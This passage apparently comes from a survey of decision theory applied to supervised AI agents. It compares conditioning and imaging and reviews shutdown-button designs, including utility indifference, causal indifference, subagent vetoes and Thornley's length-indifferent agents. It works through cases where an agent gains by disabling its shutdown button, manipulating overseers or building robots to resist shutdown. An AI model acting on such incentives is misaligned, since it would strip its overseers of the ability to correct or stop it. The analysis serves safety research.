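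In a version with a supervised agent, a controller switches the agent between two modes. Each job is equally likely to need either mode. The controller picks the right mode 90% of the time, and people stop the agent if the mode is wrong. The agent cannot tell which mode a job needs, so people stop it with probability 0.10 if it leaves the controller alone and 0.50 if it forces either mode.

Vassend thinks a decision theory should be able to express both that leaving the system alone in such cases makes no difference to the outcome and that each way of interfering makes the outcome worse. In evidential terms, the first claim is that P(I | leave it alone) equals P(I). But P(I) is an average of the conditional probabilities for the three acts. If forcing either mode gives a probability above that average, leaving the controller alone must give one below it, so the first claim is false.

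For example, if the agent has a credence of 0.1 in forcing each mode, P(I) is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.18. Conditioning on leaving the controller alone lowers this to 0.10, as if doing nothing helped. There is also no common cause to condition on, since nothing here influences both the agent's act and the suitability of the mode. Vassend's proof does not require agents to have credences about their own acts, only that their other credences be consistent with some assignment of credences to those acts.

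Vassend's own causal account satisfies both claims because its baseline is how the system behaves without interference, where the probability of being stopped is 0.10. The agent's acts change that system and have no probabilities within it.

The result supports imaging less than it may seem to, because the difference comes from the separate baseline. The agent's act provides no evidence in this example, so imaging on leaving the controller alone also gives 0.10, and the agent's overall credence that people will stop it is still 0.18. Vassend considers whether evidential decision theorists could keep a second probability function to supply such a baseline, and replies that only causal reasoning would give them a motive to do so. This is a good argument for including causal knowledge in deliberation, but conditioning and imaging lead to the same choice here.

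### Lewis against Sobel

Causal decision theorists also disagree about how to calculate their own score. Lewis averaged over hypotheses about how things depend on what the agent does, such as the two builds in the running example. With K for one of these *dependency hypotheses*, Lewis's formula is:

Score of A = the sum, over all K, of P(K) × V(A and K)

V(A and K) is the average value of the worlds where A and K are both true, weighted by their probabilities given A and K. Sobel's formula uses the imaging weights T_A(v, w), with chance as their source:

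Score of A = the sum, over all worlds v and w, of P(v) × T_A(v, w) × V(w)

Lewis thought the difference was minor. Rabinowicz (2009) shows in *Letters from Long Ago* that Lewis's formula is also a form of imaging, in which T_A(v, w) is the agent's credence in w given A and the dependency hypothesis that holds in v. Both formulas give 6.80 for the fast method in the running example.

Lewis's and Sobel's formulas differ if some hypothesis rules out the act. Suppose sound builds never use the fast method. The agent's credence in being sound and using the fast method is then 0, so V(A and sound) is undefined and Lewis's formula gives no score. Sobel's formula still gives 6.80 if there is a fact about how likely people would be to stop a sound build that used the fast method.

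Lewis answered that no reasonable agent is absolutely certain about such things, because absolute certainty amounts to resolving never to change one's mind. Rabinowicz replies that this answer does not help if there is no possible world where A and the hypothesis are both true. In that case the agent has nothing to be open-minded about, but it may still make sense to ask what the chances would be if the agent did A.

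Rabinowicz also proves that Lewis's formula conflicts with a natural rule for imaging, under which A-worlds keep all of their probability and other worlds may divide theirs. The proof takes three steps:

1. Group together the worlds that have the same chances under every act. All the worlds in a group then distribute their probability in the same way when the agent supposes A.
2. Suppose that a group contains an A-world u. By the rule, u sends all of its probability to itself.
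3. Every other world in the group must therefore also send all of its probability to u, so none of them divides it.

If any world in a group divides its probability, the group cannot contain an A-world, so Lewis's weights for it are undefined. Lewis responded in a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz by rejecting the rule for chances, since a fair coin that is in fact about to land heads still has a 50% chance of landing tails. Rabinowicz thinks the problem remains, because Sobel thought a reasonable person might accept the rule, and Lewis's version would make it incoherent.

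The formulas can also disagree if the agent has a reliable tip about how a chance event will turn out. Lewis's weights reflect the tip because they are the agent's credences, whereas Sobel's reflect only the chances. Lewis did not want to apply his theory to such cases. His letter describes someone who could spend everything they have on armour before a battle but has excellent reason to trust news from the future that they will survive. Lewis had no idea whether buying the armour would be rational. *Decision and foreknowledge* argues that such cases create no new problem for causal decision theory.

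*The Faulty Signal Problem* (2018) uses another counterexample to argue that Lewis's theory fails to give a recommendation in more cases than Rabinowicz had recognised. It also objects more generally that Lewis's use of conditioning treats the agent as a source of evidence, as the evidential theory does. On this view, a genuinely causal theory has to use imaging.

Sobel often explained his score using a special conditional, which is true if the outcome already obtains and would still obtain, or if it would come about as a causal consequence of the act. Schwarz objects in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that this causal restriction is either redundant or makes the weights on the possible worlds add up to less than 1, which pulls the score towards 0.

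### An estimate that changes as the agent makes up its mind

Imaging keeps the agent's credence in a fault fixed when it supposes an act, but that credence can still change as the agent becomes more confident about what it will do. The standard example of the trouble this causes is Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus*. You must travel to Aleppo or Damascus. Death is waiting in the city he predicted you would choose, and you survive only if you go to the other one.

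In Gallow's version, the prediction is right 90% of the time if you go to Damascus and 60% of the time if you go to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 and death 0. If a is your credence that you will go to Aleppo, going there has a causal score of 9 − 5a and going to Damascus has a score of 1 + 5a. Aleppo scores higher when a is below 0.8 and Damascus scores higher when a is above 0.8, so once you settle on either city, the other scores higher.

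Newcomb's problem is less troublesome, because your expectations change both scores by the same amount and never reverse their order.

The running example turns out to resemble Death in Damascus, since faulty builds do better with the slow method and using the fast method is a sign of a fault. Suppose the agent becomes more confident that it will use the fast method while its credence in a fault given each method stays the same. This way of revising beliefs is known as *Jeffrey conditioning*. The causal scores change as follows:

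| Credence that it will use the fast method | Credence in a fault | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.03 | 7.84 | 7.07 |
| 0.26 | 0.20 | 6.80 | 6.24 |
| 0.961 | 0.667 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Almost 1 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.88 |

The agent starts out preferring the fast method. But once it is more than about 96% confident that it will use that method, the slow one scores slightly higher. The scores from conditioning stay at 3.85 and 7.07, because they do not depend on how likely the agent thinks each act is.

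Skyrms proposed treating deliberation as a process with feedback. As Fusco explains, the agent raises its credence in acts that score above its current average and lowers its credence in those that score below. It then recalculates the scores and repeats the process until nothing changes. In the running example, the process would end at 0.961, where the agent is indifferent between the methods.

The table assumes that the agent's growing confidence is as strong a sign of a fault as the choices in the logs were, which may be wrong. If the agent can tell that its calculation is leading it to the fast method, and a sound build would have made the same calculation, its confidence isn't evidence of a fault. Its credence in a fault should then stay at 0.20, and the instability disappears.

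Expectations can also reinforce themselves. In one of Fusco's examples, a good predictor leaves you $10 in Hoboken if she predicts you will stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicts you will go there. If you start out 75% confident that you will stay, staying has an expected payoff of $7.50 and going has one of $3.75. Skyrms's process therefore makes you increasingly confident that you will stay, even though you would expect $15 if you were confident of going. Fusco prefers a more permissive theory, which allows you to move towards Secaucus even though your expected payoff falls before it rises.

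### Proposals that combine imaging with conditioning

The philosopher Andy Egan used a case like the running example to argue against causal decision theory. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and wants to shoot only if she would hit him. She may have a brain lesion that causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. She is fairly confident that her aim is good and does not expect to shoot, so shooting has a high causal score. But shooting would be strong evidence that she has the lesion and will miss.

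Egan concluded that Mary should not shoot. She should use the credence she would have in "if I shot, I would hit him" after learning that she had shot. This seems to be a compromise, because it uses a causal conditional but allows the act to count as evidence about causes. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, strengthens a result of Gibbard and Harper which shows that the compromise amounts to ordinary conditioning. Applied to human intervention, the proof is as follows:

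1. By the ratio formula, the credence in "if A, people would stop the agent" given A is the probability that this conditional and A are both true, divided by P(A).
2. In a world where A is true, the nearest A-world is that world itself. The conditional is therefore true there exactly when people stop the agent.
3. So the probability in step 1 is P(I and A) / P(A), which is P(I | A).

In the running example, the agent's credence in the conditional is 0.32 at first and 0.615 given that it uses the fast method. An agent that followed Egan's proposal would choose exactly as an evidential agent does, and would also take one box in Newcomb's problem, where Egan thinks the causal theory is right. Fusco proves that the same result holds if the conditional is about the chance of being stopped.

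Gallow's proposal avoids this collapse by distinguishing two kinds of news. An act can provide news about how good the world already is, and an agent should ignore that. It can also provide news about how much better or worse the act would make things, and an agent should take that into account. To apply this to two acts, we score both of them using the credences the agent would have after choosing one, and then do the same for the other:

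| If the agent learned that it was using | Credence in a fault | Fast method | Slow method | How much its choice improves on the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fast method | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.88 | −0.03 |
| The slow method | 0.03 | 7.84 | 7.07 | −0.77 |

The agent should use the fast method. Choosing either method is evidence that the other would have been better, but the shortfall is much smaller for the fast one. Choosing the slow method also brings good news about the build, but that news raises both scores in the bottom row, so it largely cancels out. By the same rule, contestants on the game show should open both doors, and in Death in Damascus you should go to Aleppo, with a shortfall of 2 instead of 8.

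These recommendations do not depend on how confident the agent is about what it will do, which is a clear advantage over the usual causal score. But Gallow admits that the theory sometimes favours an act that the agent, having chosen it, would expect to be worse than an alternative. In unusual cases, it even favours an act that is worse than some alternative whatever the world is like. Choices among three or more acts also need extra rules.

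### Supposing a different act in a deterministic world

The causal argument assumes that an agent can suppose a different act while holding everything outside its control fixed. This is impossible if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the laws and the state of the world at any one time then determine everything else that happens. For the agent to act differently, the past or the laws would have to be different.

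Lewis's answer was to keep the past the same until shortly before the act and allow a small violation of the actual laws. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* discusses an odd consequence that Cian Dorr noticed. Suppose Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if somebody had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and his career would have been a mistake.

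Arif Ahmed turned this consequence into an argument against causal decision theory. Suppose you are almost certain that a set of laws L is true, and you must take one of two bets. One pays $1 if L is true, and the other pays $1 if L is false. If L is true and you bet on it, taking the other bet would have required a violation of L, so on Lewis's account L would have been false and you would have won that bet too. The bet against L therefore scores at least as high, even though it seems obvious that you should bet on L. Schwarz points out that letting the past vary instead causes a similar problem for someone convinced of a highly specific hypothesis about the past.

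In another of Ahmed's cases, the bets concern a proposition H about the distant past:

| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Bold | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

You are almost certain of the laws, and you know they imply that you will take the cautious bet if H is true and the bold one if H is false. If you hold the past fixed, the bold bet always pays $9 more, but anyone who takes it should expect to lose $1, while anyone who takes the cautious bet should expect to win $1. McNamara thinks the cautious bet is clearly right. Adam Elga thinks causal decision theorists are under pressure to take the bold one, because the argument for it is the same as their argument for taking both boxes.

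Elga also proved that the difficulty goes beyond Lewis's account of similarity. Let D be a deterministic theory that you are very confident is true, and let H describe the initial conditions that would make you raise your hand if D is true. You face two decisions, in each of which you can raise your hand (R) or keep it down (K):

- In the bet on D, raising your hand wins if D is true, and keeping it down wins if D is false.
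- In the Newcomb problem, you get a large prize if H is true, and keeping your hand down earns a small bonus either way.

Causal decision theorists would like to raise their hand in the bet on D and keep it down in the Newcomb problem, however small the bonus is compared with the prize. The proof that they cannot do both, if they use the same credences, can be put like this:

1. To raise your hand in the bet on D, you need P(D \ R) to be greater than P(not-D \ K).
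2. To keep your hand down in the Newcomb problem for any size of bonus, you need P(H \ R) to be no greater than P(H \ K).
3. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true. So P(D \ R) is no greater than P(H \ R).
4. If you keep your hand down and H is true, D must be false. So P(H \ K) is no greater than P(not-D \ K).
5. Steps 2, 3 and 4 together make P(D \ R) no greater than P(not-D \ K), which contradicts step 1.

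The proof holds for any method of supposition that assigns zero probability to the combinations that steps 3 and 4 rule out.

Fusco replies that the credences need not be the same in both decisions. Learning what the prizes are can change how likely you think you are to raise your hand, and therefore your credence in H. You could start both decisions with the same credences and end up with different ones by the time you act. This reply does not help if you face both decisions at once. But then the payoffs add up, and keeping your hand down is no longer better in every case unless the bonus is larger than the stake on D. Causal decision theorists are not committed to a particular choice in that combined problem.

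McNamara instead makes the nearest world depend on context. In each context, some question is salient, and its answer must stay the same in the nearest world where you act differently. If the question is whether L is true, you hold L fixed and bet on it. This also explains why, after a coin lands heads, we think someone who declined a bet on heads would have won it. The weak point of this account is the choice of question, especially for an agent that deliberates alone and has no conversation to make one salient.

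Others have proposed larger changes. On Gallow's account of conditionals, neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if you had chosen differently. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory and Ahmed's cases support the evidential one, so we need a new theory. On Kment's theory, an option's value depends on how likely a good outcome is in worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not causally affect.

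A supervised agent can face a similar problem without any assumptions about physics. Suppose its program will output "slow" on a certain input, and an overseer has already run an exact copy on that input. We could imagine the agent outputting "fast" because its hardware departs from the program just this once, which would leave the copy's output and the overseer's decision unchanged. Or we could imagine that the program was different, in which case the copy would have output "fast" too. Which of these we assume matters much less if people respond only to what the agent does and to visible signs of a fault.

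### Which theory language models follow

Language models have given a mix of evidential and causal answers in tests. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) reports that models current in early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem, which is the evidential answer. But they chose to smoke when a common cause produces both smoking and cancer, which is the causal answer. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to take one box.

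This combination does not fit simple conditioning or imaging with the past held fixed. It would fit functional decision theory, or an evidential theory with a tickle defence that works for smoking but not for the predictor. Both problems are famous, though, so models may be repeating common answers from their training data. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of how they would estimate their own chance of being stopped.

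*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a set of questions that separates attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself, from the ability to reason correctly about such problems. But even answers to attitude questions can be hard to interpret. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that acts more like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counted as a causal answer, but someone could answer "No" without accepting causal decision theory.

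Training can change which decision theory a model favors. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the language model Kimi K2.6 played a game against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. After reinforcement learning on such games, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is the correct theory, in a comparison using 1,000 samples.

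This may be because defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. If training compares the two acts against the same mixture of opponents, it rewards defection, even though two cooperating copies do better than two defecting ones. Developers could similarly influence an agent's reasoning by penalising it whenever people stop it. Comparing acts under the same kind of supervision would favour the causal estimate, but rewarding whole policies after overseers have had a chance to predict them could favour the evidential one.

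## Shutdown-button designs and the supposition that the button is pressed

So far, the agent has mostly supposed that it acts and estimated how likely people are to stop it. Shutdown-button designs mostly have the agent suppose instead that the button is pressed, or is not pressed, and work out what follows. The choice between conditioning and imaging arises in both cases. The imaged values below are again calculations, not published results.

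### The three-step model

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe an agent that acts twice. It takes a first action a1, then observes whether the programmers have pressed its shutdown button, then takes a second action. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine these into a single function U that meets five conditions:

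- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause a press.
- It makes sure that any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The agent chooses its first action, a1, by averaging over what it might observe, using a probability written p(o ; a1). Soares and colleagues describe this as the probability that an agent that has taken a1 will observe o. Both P(o | a1) and P(o \ a1) fit that description.

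The simplest way to combine the two functions is to give the agent U_N if nobody presses the button, and a fixed value c if somebody does and it shuts down. Theorem 1 in the paper is that if c is too low, the agent will pay to make a press less likely. Suppose that its default action is worth v without a press and leads to a press with probability p. A costlier action is worth v − x without a press, but lowers the probability of a press by d. The scores are:

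Default action: (1 − p) × v + p × c

Costlier action: (1 − p + d) × (v − x) + (p − d) × c

The action that sacrifices more utility scores higher whenever c is below v − x − (1 − p) × x/d. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where c is too high and the agent will sacrifice utility to get its button pressed.

This algebra holds on both readings of p(o ; a1), but p and d take different values. In the running example, if a stop counts as a press and unstopped fast and slow runs are worth 10 and 8 as before, conditioning gives p = 0.615 and d = 0.499. The agent then gives up 2 to be stopped less often whenever c is below 6.46. Imaging gives p = 0.32 and d = 0.10, so the agent does so only if c is below −5.6.

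If the overseer only predicts the method, d is 0.8 under conditioning and 0 under imaging, so an agent that uses imaging has no reason to give anything up.

Imaging therefore removes the incentive to sacrifice utility for acts that are merely good news about the button, but not the incentive to disable the button. Suppose that disabling it lowers v from 10 to 9 and cuts the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.01, that c is 0, and that the agent's choice is not evidence about anything else. Leaving the button alone then scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and disabling it scores 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 on either reading.

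### Utility indifference

If the programmers set c to the most that the agent can get without a press, the agent has nothing to gain from steering toward or away from one, as long as its prospects don't change. An agent that wins a lottery after they have fixed c has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

*Utility indifference*, a technique due to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the balance for each action. In the three-step model, the agent's utility is U_N without a press and U_S + f(a1) with one, where

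f(a1) = E[U_N | no press ; a1] − E[U_S | press ; a1]

E stands for expected value. The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the value it expects from shutting down.

Theorem 4 states that an agent with this utility function prefers whichever first action has the higher value of E[U_N | no press ; a1]. The proof is short:

1. Without a press, the agent's utility is U_N, so its expected utility given no press is E[U_N | no press ; a1].
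2. With a press, its expected utility is E[U_S | press ; a1] + f(a1).
3. Substituting the definition of f cancels the U_S terms and leaves E[U_N | no press ; a1].
4. The expected utility of a1 is a weighted average of the results of steps 1 and 3. These are equal, so the weights make no difference.

The weights are the probabilities of a press and of no press. Disabling the button now scores 9 and leaving it alone scores 10, no matter how likely a press is. Both probabilities must be above 0 for every action, or one of the terms in f is undefined.

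The agent acts as though nobody will press the button, so it is careless about shutdown. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. Making the machinery halt on command lowers U_N by 1 unit, while machinery that fails to halt would lower U_S by 1,000 units after a press. By Theorem 4, only the 1-unit loss affects the agent's choice, because f offsets the 1,000-unit loss. The agent therefore will not make the machinery stoppable, which violates the fourth condition.

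A better utility function may not be enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises these results in a theorem about agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Under this theorem, no single reward function meets all five conditions across a class of problems in which the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its rewards. Several later proposals change the agent's probabilities instead of its utility function.

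### The coin and the arm

Another fault of utility indifference comes from conditioning on the button not being pressed. Suppose the agent will see a coin toss, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can just watch, or it can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

Watching has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though committing to press the button on tails does not make tails less likely.

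The same reasoning would lead the agent to take a one-in-a-million chance of 10 over a certain 9, provided it could arrange for the button to be pressed whenever it lost. If someone else had installed an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove the arm, since leaving it in place scores 0 and removing it scores 5.

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory and suggest that counterfactual reasoning, in place of conditional reasoning, might cure it. They leave the details to future work. We can test the suggestion by imaging on "no press" once the agent has built the arm:

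| World | Probability before | Conditioned on no press | Imaged, coin held fixed | Imaged, arm's rule held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tails, press | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, no press | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value of building the arm | | 10 | 5 | 10 |

If we hold the coin fixed, the nearest alternative to the world with tails and a press is one where the coin still lands tails but the button isn't pressed. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching, so any small penalty for building it makes watching the better choice. If we instead hold fixed the rule that the arm presses the button exactly when the coin lands tails, the coin's result has to change, which would be backtracking, and building the arm is worth 10 again. So imaging helps only if the similarity ordering holds the coin's result fixed.

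The world that makes the difference is the one where the coin lands tails and the button isn't pressed. Its prior probability is 0, so neither conditioning nor sharing weight according to the priors can give it any weight. The agent has to get that weight from something else, such as a structural equation for the button.

A slightly unreliable arm would also work. If it jams 1% of the time, the world with tails and no press has a prior probability of 0.005. Sharing probability by prior weight among worlds with the same coin result then gives exactly 5, while conditioning still gives 10 × 0.5/0.505 = 9.90.

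Imaging on "no press" still gives an agent no reason to prepare for a press or maintain the shutdown machinery, because the agent values its actions only by what would happen without a press.

### Taylor's die

In Jessica Taylor's proposal, a three-sided die controls two mechanisms in the button. With a tiny probability ε, one mechanism holds the button up even if someone pushes it. With the same probability, the other pushes the button down by itself. The rest of the time the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die.

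The agent gets utility only when one of the mechanisms acts. It gets U_N, multiplied by q, if the mechanism holds the button up, and U_S, multiplied by 1 − q, if the mechanism pushes it down. A plan therefore scores

ε × (q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)])

The do-operations appear because the die is independent of everything else. Learning that a mechanism held the button up gives the agent no evidence about the coin or what people wanted, so an agent that can only condition still gets the answer that imaging would give. Building the arm is worth 5 in the U_N part of the score. With q at one half, the agent also makes its machinery stoppable, because it gives equal weight to the 1 unit of U_N and the 1,000 units of U_S.

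The agent has no reason to press the button or guard it, because pressing it makes no difference in the worlds the agent cares about. But it has a reason to gather resources and put off important decisions until it has seen whether the button was pressed.

Taylor found two problems with this design. One is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose people try to press the button in half of all runs, and someone offers the agent a bet that is void if the button is pressed. If the button stays up, the agent wins 2 if people tried to press it and loses 1 if they did not. In reality, when the button stays up, people have almost never tried to press it, so the agent almost always loses when the bet stands. But the agent's U_N counts only in worlds where the mechanism held the button up, and people tried to press it in half of those. The agent therefore expects to gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

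A utility-indifferent agent would refuse this bet but accept other bad ones. For example, it would take a bet that wins 1 if the button stays up and loses 1,000 if someone presses it, because f would offset the loss.

The other problem is that if people push the button and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent by other means, which would lower U_N. The agent therefore has an incentive to prevent those attempts in advance, for instance by manipulating the people who might make them.

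In the earlier stuck-button case, the probability of another attempt was 0.55 on the supposition of a jam and 0.10 given that the button stayed up. If another attempt would lower U_N by 10, an agent of Taylor's kind would give up as much as 5.5 units of U_N to prevent it, and a utility-indifferent agent would give up as much as 1. Holding the past fixed solves the problem of the arm but strengthens the incentive to prevent another attempt, because under the supposition the person still wants to stop the agent but the button has no effect.

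Taylor attributed both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all of the actual probability. Taylor thought a form of indifference without causal counterfactuals would be better, but it was unclear whether one exists.

### Causal indifference and its guarantee

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call this approach *causal indifference* and prove what it can guarantee. In their version, a person may ask the agent to shut down, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

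E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

Here R_N is the reward for the agent's task, and R_S is a penalty of k if the agent has not shut down. The aim is a plan that is *shutdown instructable*, which means that it has three properties:

- **Obedience.** If we set the request by a do-operation, the agent and anything it has built are certain to shut down.
- **Vigilance.** The person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect it to be better for them than letting the agent continue.
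- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the person below a neutral level of utility. This rules out agents that make themselves too important to turn off.

The theorem makes two assumptions. Some obedient plan must exist, and for every large enough penalty, the plans with the highest score must ensure vigilance and be cautious. Causal indifference then produces a shutdown-instructable plan for some value of k. The argument for obedience runs roughly as follows:

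1. Suppose that the expected task reward of every plan lies between −R and R.
2. A plan that fails to shut down with probability d under do(request) scores at most R − k × d.
3. An obedient plan pays no penalty, so it scores at least −R.
4. If k is greater than 2R/d, the obedient plan therefore scores higher. There are finitely many plans, so some k is large enough to beat every disobedient one.

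If R is 10 and every disobedient plan fails at least 1% of the time, any penalty above 2,000 is enough.

Utility indifference needs stronger assumptions than causal indifference and gives a weaker result. The agent must still be able to obey after whatever first action it prefers, every plan must be cautious, and a request must be neither impossible nor certain under any plan. Even then, Carey and Everitt prove only that the agent obeys in situations that actually arise. Causal indifference requires only that one obedient plan exists, because the penalty under do(request) gives the agent a reason to keep shutdown possible.

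The guarantee depends on vigilance, which the theorem assumes. Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in which a person is equally likely to want the agent shut down or left running. The agent can manipulate the person, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown they want. The manipulation also raises the agent's score even if we hold the request fixed. Under both kinds of indifference, the agent manipulates the person and then obeys whatever request follows. The person's average utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

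The score that causal indifference maximises does not include an estimate, such as P(I \ A), of how likely a request is under each act. An agent therefore gains nothing by changing that probability, but it also has no reason to avoid changing it as a side effect. To require the agent to leave the person's judgement alone, a designer would have to put such an estimate back.

### Two subagents with a veto each

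John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, give the two do-operations to separate subagents within one agent. The task subagent maximises its utility under do(no press), and the shutdown subagent maximises a different utility under do(press). Each can veto any action, and after a veto the whole agent takes a default action. Wentworth and Lorell make three claims about how this would work:

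- The subagents will agree that the one whose supposition comes true takes control afterwards. Each acts as though it is certain to win this bet.
- Until then, every action must be at least as good as the default for both of them. The shutdown subagent would veto building machinery that ignored shutdown commands.
- Neither subagent will try to influence the button, because each supposes that its state does not depend on anything else.

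They are least confident of the last claim, because bets with outside agents that do not share these suppositions might create an incentive to interfere.

An exchange in the comments shows how important it is to use do-operations. One commenter imagined three equally likely scenarios: people press the button, people leave it alone, or the agent gains control of it. In the third scenario, the task subagent gets 6 and the shutdown subagent gets −6. In the other two, both get 0. The subagents can agree beforehand on what to do with the button if they gain control of it.

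| Agreed plan | Task subagent, conditioning on no press | Shutdown subagent, conditioning on a press | Task subagent, do(no press) | Shutdown subagent, do(press) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it up | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the subagents condition, both prefer to leave the button up, because doing so adds a good scenario to those the task subagent considers and removes a bad one from those the shutdown subagent considers. The reply was that the commenter had conditioned where the proposal uses a do-operation. Under do-operations, shown in the last two columns, each scenario keeps its probability of 1/3 and the plan makes no difference to either subagent.

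The commenter accepted this but worried that the subagents might be willing to lock the button in a vault, since both want an accurate reading of it and neither expects people to affect it. Wentworth and Lorell concede that their agent would not actively keep the button working or protect its operators.

Taylor's bad bets also remain a problem. One suggested remedy is a third subagent that keeps the original beliefs and only tries to make money by betting against the others. It might correct the agent's overall probabilities, but it might also bring back an incentive to influence the button, and nobody in the discussion gave an argument either way.

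Another commenter asked whether the shutdown subagent would veto every long-term investment because it expects no later steps in which to recover the cost. The answer was that this depends on the shutdown subagent's utility function, which need not count the same costs as the task subagent's.

### Four ways to suppose that something did not happen

These designs differ in what the agent holds fixed when it supposes that the button is or isn't pressed. Stuart Armstrong separates four possibilities in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, using the example of a juror. A journalist blurts out in court that the accused took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if the accused had not taken part. The juror has also seen the accused's gang tattoo, and believes that everyone in the gang joined the brawl.

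The last column of this table applies each method to the coin and the arm, on the supposition that the button stays up:

| Kind of counterfactual | What the juror keeps | What the juror changes | Value of building the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (do-operation) | All observations, and whatever led up to the brawl | The link from its causes to the brawl | 5 |
| Evidential (conditioning) | All observations and all causal links | Beliefs about whatever led up to the brawl | 10 |
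| Closest world | As much as possible, by some measure of distance | Observations too, if that is the smaller change | 5 or 10, depending on the measure |
| Closest model | The outlook of a similar juror who knows less | The juror's own special knowledge | 5, if the model leaves out the arm |

Both the causal and the evidential juror have to explain why the journalist and the judge spoke as they did if there was no brawl. The most likely explanation may be a conspiracy against the accused, which would suggest innocence, and the judge surely didn't mean to suggest that. The evidential juror must also explain the tattoo, perhaps by imagining someone who tattoos people in their sleep. In the closest world without a brawl, the remark and the tattoo can be absent.

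The conspiracy comes from keeping observations of the brawl's effects after the do-operation. In Pearl's order of steps, the juror would first learn from the remark, then remove the brawl, and the remark would disappear with it. An agent that is planning ahead doesn't have this problem, because it has not yet observed any effects of a press. An agent would have the problem if it had seen a warning light come on and then had to suppose that nobody had pressed the button.

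The causal answer also depends on the direction of causation. If belonging to the gang led to the brawl, removing the brawl leaves the accused in the gang, but if the brawl was an initiation, removing it also removes the membership. Armstrong concludes that the right counterfactual depends on why someone wants it. For a shutdown button, the purpose is to stop the agent from gaining by a press or by its absence. That favours the causal counterfactual, but it doesn't settle whether to set the button, the person's request or the person's decision.

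### Ignoring how likely each run length is

In 2025 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a design in which the agent never weighs the chance of being shut down at all. Its designers train it to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where the length is the time until it receives a shutdown signal. Between runs of different lengths, it chooses at random. Thornley proves that with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. If every length is possible under every act, we can write its score as

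Score of A = the sum, over all lengths L, of w(L) × V(A and L)

This formula has the same form as the two formulas for expected utility, but it uses constant weights w(L) where the evidential theory uses P(L | A) and the causal theory uses P(L \ A). If the agent does not use the chance of shutdown, its choice can't depend on whether that chance is calculated by conditioning or by imaging on the act.

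In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow a shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| Act | Probability of a short run | Paperclips in a short run | Paperclips in a long run | Ordinary expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists. Thornley's agent allows the shutdown, because allowing it is better by one paperclip at each length.

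However, the value V(A and L) is an average over worlds where the run has length L, so a run's length can be evidence about other facts. Suppose an agent has earned 2, and a coin toss will decide whether its next step is worth 0 or 3. If the step is worth 0, people will let the agent continue. If it is worth 3, they will stop the agent before the step with probability 0.8. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that would resist on its behalf if the step is worth 3, cutting that probability to 0.2.

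Given a long run, the agent expects 2.5 without the robot and 3.33 with it, because the robot makes a long run better evidence that the step is worth 3. Given a short run, the agent gets 2 either way. So it builds the robot if doing so is free. Thornley accepts this but expects such robots to cost something. At a cost of 1, the values with the robot fall to 2.33 for a long run and 1 for a short run, so the agent doesn't build it.

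This fault is similar to the one with the coin and the arm, and imaging on the length of the run would remove it. If we hold the coin fixed and suppose a long run, the agent expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 whether or not it builds the robot. But the agent would then be supposing that people who wanted to stop it had somehow failed to send the signal, which could bring back Taylor's problem with other attempts.

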